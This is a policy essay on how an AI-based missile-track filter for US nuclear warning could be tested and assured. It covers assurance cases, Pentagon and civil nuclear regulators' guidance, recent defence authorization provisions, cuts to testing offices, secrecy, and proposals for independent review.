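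Bias matters because a favourable case is informative only if a bad system would be unlikely to get one. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a good filter gets a favourable case 95 per cent of the time and a bad one 80 per cent. If the filter was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, a favourable case raises the chance that it is good from 50 per cent to only 54. If a tougher review cut the bad filter's rate to 20 per cent, a favourable case would raise that chance to 83 per cent.

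Defenders of assurance cases reply that a second team should attack the case before anyone accepts it. That team can look for missing hazards, build inputs to break each sub-claim, and ask what result would have made the developers abandon their case. An explicit argument makes this easier because the team can see which premise to attack. The Air Force's cross-check of launch software, which uses separate staff and secret methods, is an unusually strict form of independent challenge.

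This is a good reply as long as the challenge is real. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave criticised the company for endorsing the work without checking it properly. A second team that borrows the developers' simulator and labelled tracks will inherit the developers' mistakes. One easy safeguard is to set the acceptance criteria, including the filter's threshold, before anyone sees the test results.

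### What the Pentagon asks for

The Department of Defense's guidebook advises government test teams but sets no pass mark. It says comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Standard experimental designs test selected points and assume that a system behaves smoothly between them, which makes a learned model look more predictable than it is. The guidebook therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and searching for the worst cases by using each result to choose the next test.

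Where tests can't provide enough evidence, the guidebook allows simulation, formal methods and sometimes evidence about how the developers worked. It also advises testers to get involved before the government signs a contract. A standard contract may not give the government access to the training data or details of the model. Without that access, testers couldn't check whether a contractor had kept the test tracks out of training, and the first sub-claim in the filter's case would rest on the contractor's word.

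Different authorities then certify different properties, such as safety, cybersecurity and the ability to work with other systems. Kapusta and colleagues argue that this division can hide faults. A cybersecurity team may look for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, and both may approve the system without testing what manipulated sensor data could make the robot do.

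The proposed framework would bring these findings into one assurance case. Developers would prepare a plan, establish the case, and then maintain it while the system is in service. They could reuse existing safety and security documents, which should save time. Approval would depend on continued monitoring, which would suit a track filter because the evidence for it loses value whenever its sensors or software change. The framework leaves the choice of risk assessment methods to the developers.

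### What civil regulators ask for

In civil nuclear power, the operator has to convince an outside regulator that it has adequately controlled the risks. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out shared principles for AI in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The document shows what the regulators expect operators to think about, though it is neither a requirement nor official guidance.

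The civil regulators prefer the simplest technology that will do the job, because engineers can analyse more of the ways it might fail. The Pentagon's guidebook also treats the choice between machine learning and ordinary software as an early decision, but as a trade-off between performance, cost and time. The regulators go further and accept that in some applications the consequences of failure may be so severe that AI would be "very challenging to justify", at least until there are better ways to verify it.

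The principles sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how much the system does without people. A serious failure is more manageable if someone can verify the output before acting on it. If the system acts too quickly for that, either the AI has to work properly or something more robust has to limit the damage. A filter that flags doubtful tracks would count as verifiable if operators had time to check them, while one that removes tracks would be closer to the systems that act too quickly. But with more than 5,000 flagged tracks a month, operators might not have time to check them, and the flagging filter could then stop being verifiable without any change to its software.

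The regulators also want several independent layers of protection, so that safety never depends wholly on one element. They warn about indirect effects too, giving the example of an AI tool that recommends less maintenance on a power station's turbine. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, so the reactor's protection system has to act more often. An assessor who looked only at the turbine might miss the effect on the protection system.

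If no standard covers a use, such as AI advice in a control room, an operator would compare the system with the nearest standards, identify the gaps, and explain how it would manage each one. Later civil work, including the international exercise on anomaly detection, has made some of these expectations more specific.

The civil route would be the better model for a track filter in that the people who want the system do not decide whether the evidence is good enough. But the Pentagon can't simply copy it, because a warning centre could not shut down, as a power plant can, if a regulator refused a new tool. The centre would have to keep using its existing software, which might get worse at detecting new missiles.

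The military also faces stronger pressure to move quickly. In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The memo covers the whole department, so it does not show how officials would judge a nuclear system. That reasoning would be hard to defend for nuclear warning, where a false alarm could do far more harm than a late software update.

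### What the law requires

Congress sets much of the Pentagon's AI policy through the annual National Defense Authorization Act. In Section 1638 of the 2025 act, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, Congress stated a policy that AI should not compromise positive human action in launch decisions. The statement sets no error rate and requires no test. A filter that hid a real missile from operators or helped cause a false alarm would not conflict with it.

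The FY2026 defense authorization act has a subtitle on AI within its title on cyberspace, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, an overview of the act's nuclear provisions, covers missiles, bombers and new weapons but mentions no provision on AI.

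Section 1533, the most relevant part of the AI subtitle, requires a team led by the Pentagon's chief AI officer to write by June 2027 a standard framework for assessing AI models, covering performance, testing, documentation and security. The team must also set levels of assessment according to the risk of each use. The Pentagon then has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems.

A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most consequential systems may have few users. A track filter serving a single warning squadron could easily fall below that threshold, although an error in it might matter more than one in an office assistant with a million users. Congress could fix this by also counting as major any system that supplies data to nuclear warning.

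In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 act that would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A separate bill proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting, but the draft does not.

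The launch ban has attracted more attention, but the repository could be more useful for warning systems, which the ban would not cover. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so records of them would give testers some of the evidence they lack.

### Changes to the testing offices in 2026

The committee's draft would give the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, the job of checking that autonomous and AI systems work in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

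In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross protested after DOT&E had removed all its public reports from its website (Terrill (2026), *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Most public knowledge about tests of the infrared warning satellites comes from those reports. They gave few numbers, but outsiders could see from them where problems lay. The Pentagon says its cuts to the office will save money. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a bill of December 2026, includes a section on the availability of the office's annual reports.

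There is some evidence that staff losses have affected testing itself. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that a government watchdog found workforce cuts had let weapons reach the forces with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness and survivability. Undocumented shortfalls are particularly harmful to an assurance case because they leave no sign that evidence is missing.

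The Pentagon's oversight of AI is thinly staffed too. The office that has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio 2026, in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). President Trump has also had the chief AI office, which must lead the work under section 1533, renamed the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts want it to publish as much as it did before. The unfilled posts leave fewer independent people to challenge a claim about a learned model, but neither they nor the new name shows that anyone has lowered the standard for nuclear systems, whose surety staff work in other offices.

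### What secrecy hides, and from whom

Outsiders can't properly assess Northrop Grumman's filter without the unpublished details of its trial, above all the number of real tracks.

Some of this secrecy is clearly justified. An adversary could use a table of miss rates for each type of missile to choose which missile to fire. The total number of real tracks in a trial, or a statement that the developers had fixed the threshold in advance, would reveal much less. The government could release such facts about the quality of a test while keeping its detailed results secret.

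Secrecy also weakens scrutiny inside government, because if only a few people may see the evidence, few can find a flaw in the argument. Those with access often work for the organisation that wants the system. Nuclear Threat Initiative director Isabelle Williams says that most people who build advanced AI don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI. The number of people who know both subjects and hold the necessary clearances must be small.

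The problem is harder between rival states. Each would be the first hit by the other's mistaken launch, so each has an interest in the other's warning system being free of false alarms. But the Federation of American Scientists' memo notes that countries may have no means of verifying human control over one another's nuclear weapons, and showing that a model is sound would be harder still. An inspector who examined the model closely enough to judge it would also learn how to deceive it. If the owner allowed only a demonstration, the owner could install different software afterwards.

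States could still exchange some information. A false-alarm rate is safer to share than a miss rate, because it gives little help to someone who wants to hide a missile. They could also describe their testing procedures, or tell each other about past false alarms and how they fixed the causes. None of this would be proof, since the other side would have to trust the figures. Canada, Britain and the United States are allies, and their civil regulators share lessons openly, but even these regulators do not promise to accept a system because one of the others has.

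### Proposals for outside scrutiny

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews assess how well nuclear weapons and related systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Williams argues that AI may invalidate assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can adequately test them. She wants governments to find out where they use AI throughout the nuclear enterprise, including in intelligence analysis and targeting.

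The former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick led a fail-safe review for the Pentagon in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another independent review of nuclear safety, security and reliability in the defence authorisation act for 2022. A fail-safe review that takes account of AI was still a proposal when Williams wrote in September 2026.

The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes a framework for assessing the risks of individual AI systems before they are used in nuclear command or in maintaining the warhead stockpile. Assessors would measure how often a model presents false information confidently, using realistic and probably classified data. They would also test the model with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulate attacks on the model and its users. Several defence and nuclear agencies would write the framework, and the Pentagon's AI office and STRATCOM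 would apply it.

These tests fit a chatbot-style assistant better than a track filter, which doesn't invent text. A filter's main dangers are missed tracks, scores that ignore the base rate, and errors it shares with other parts of the system. The memo's list of risks is explicitly incomplete. The operator tests would be valuable for either kind of software, because they would measure the crew and the model together under bad conditions.

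Section 1533 is the closest law to this framework, but it covers the whole department and may leave out systems with few users. The memo also recommends giving the AI office and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a place on the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates nuclear programmes between the defence and energy departments.

The memo is weak on independence because STRATCOM, which operates the nuclear command system, would help judge tools it wants to use. STRATCOM has to be involved because nobody else knows the operational conditions as well, but another body should make the final decision on whether the evidence is sufficient. A fail-safe review is more independent by design, but a review every few years could examine a model that developers replace a month later.

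Both proposals would need many skilled staff, and the testing offices are losing such people. The memo does not estimate how many would be needed. Reviewers could save effort by concentrating on software that can hide a track, create a warning or delay an order, and by examining the assurance case and rerunning only the tests on which its argument depends most.

Reviewers working for Congress have examined nuclear warning before and published what they found, as Hart and Goldwater did in 1980 and GAO in 1981, so secrecy is a weaker objection than it first appears. Congress still uses GAO in this way. According to the Federation of American Scientists' overview, the 2026 act requires the head of GAO to review whether the Air Force's annual report on its new nuclear bomber, the B-21, is sufficient. Congress could similarly ask GAO to publish how many real tracks the track filter's trial contained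 and whether the developers set the threshold beforehand, and to leave the miss rates for each missile in a classified annex.
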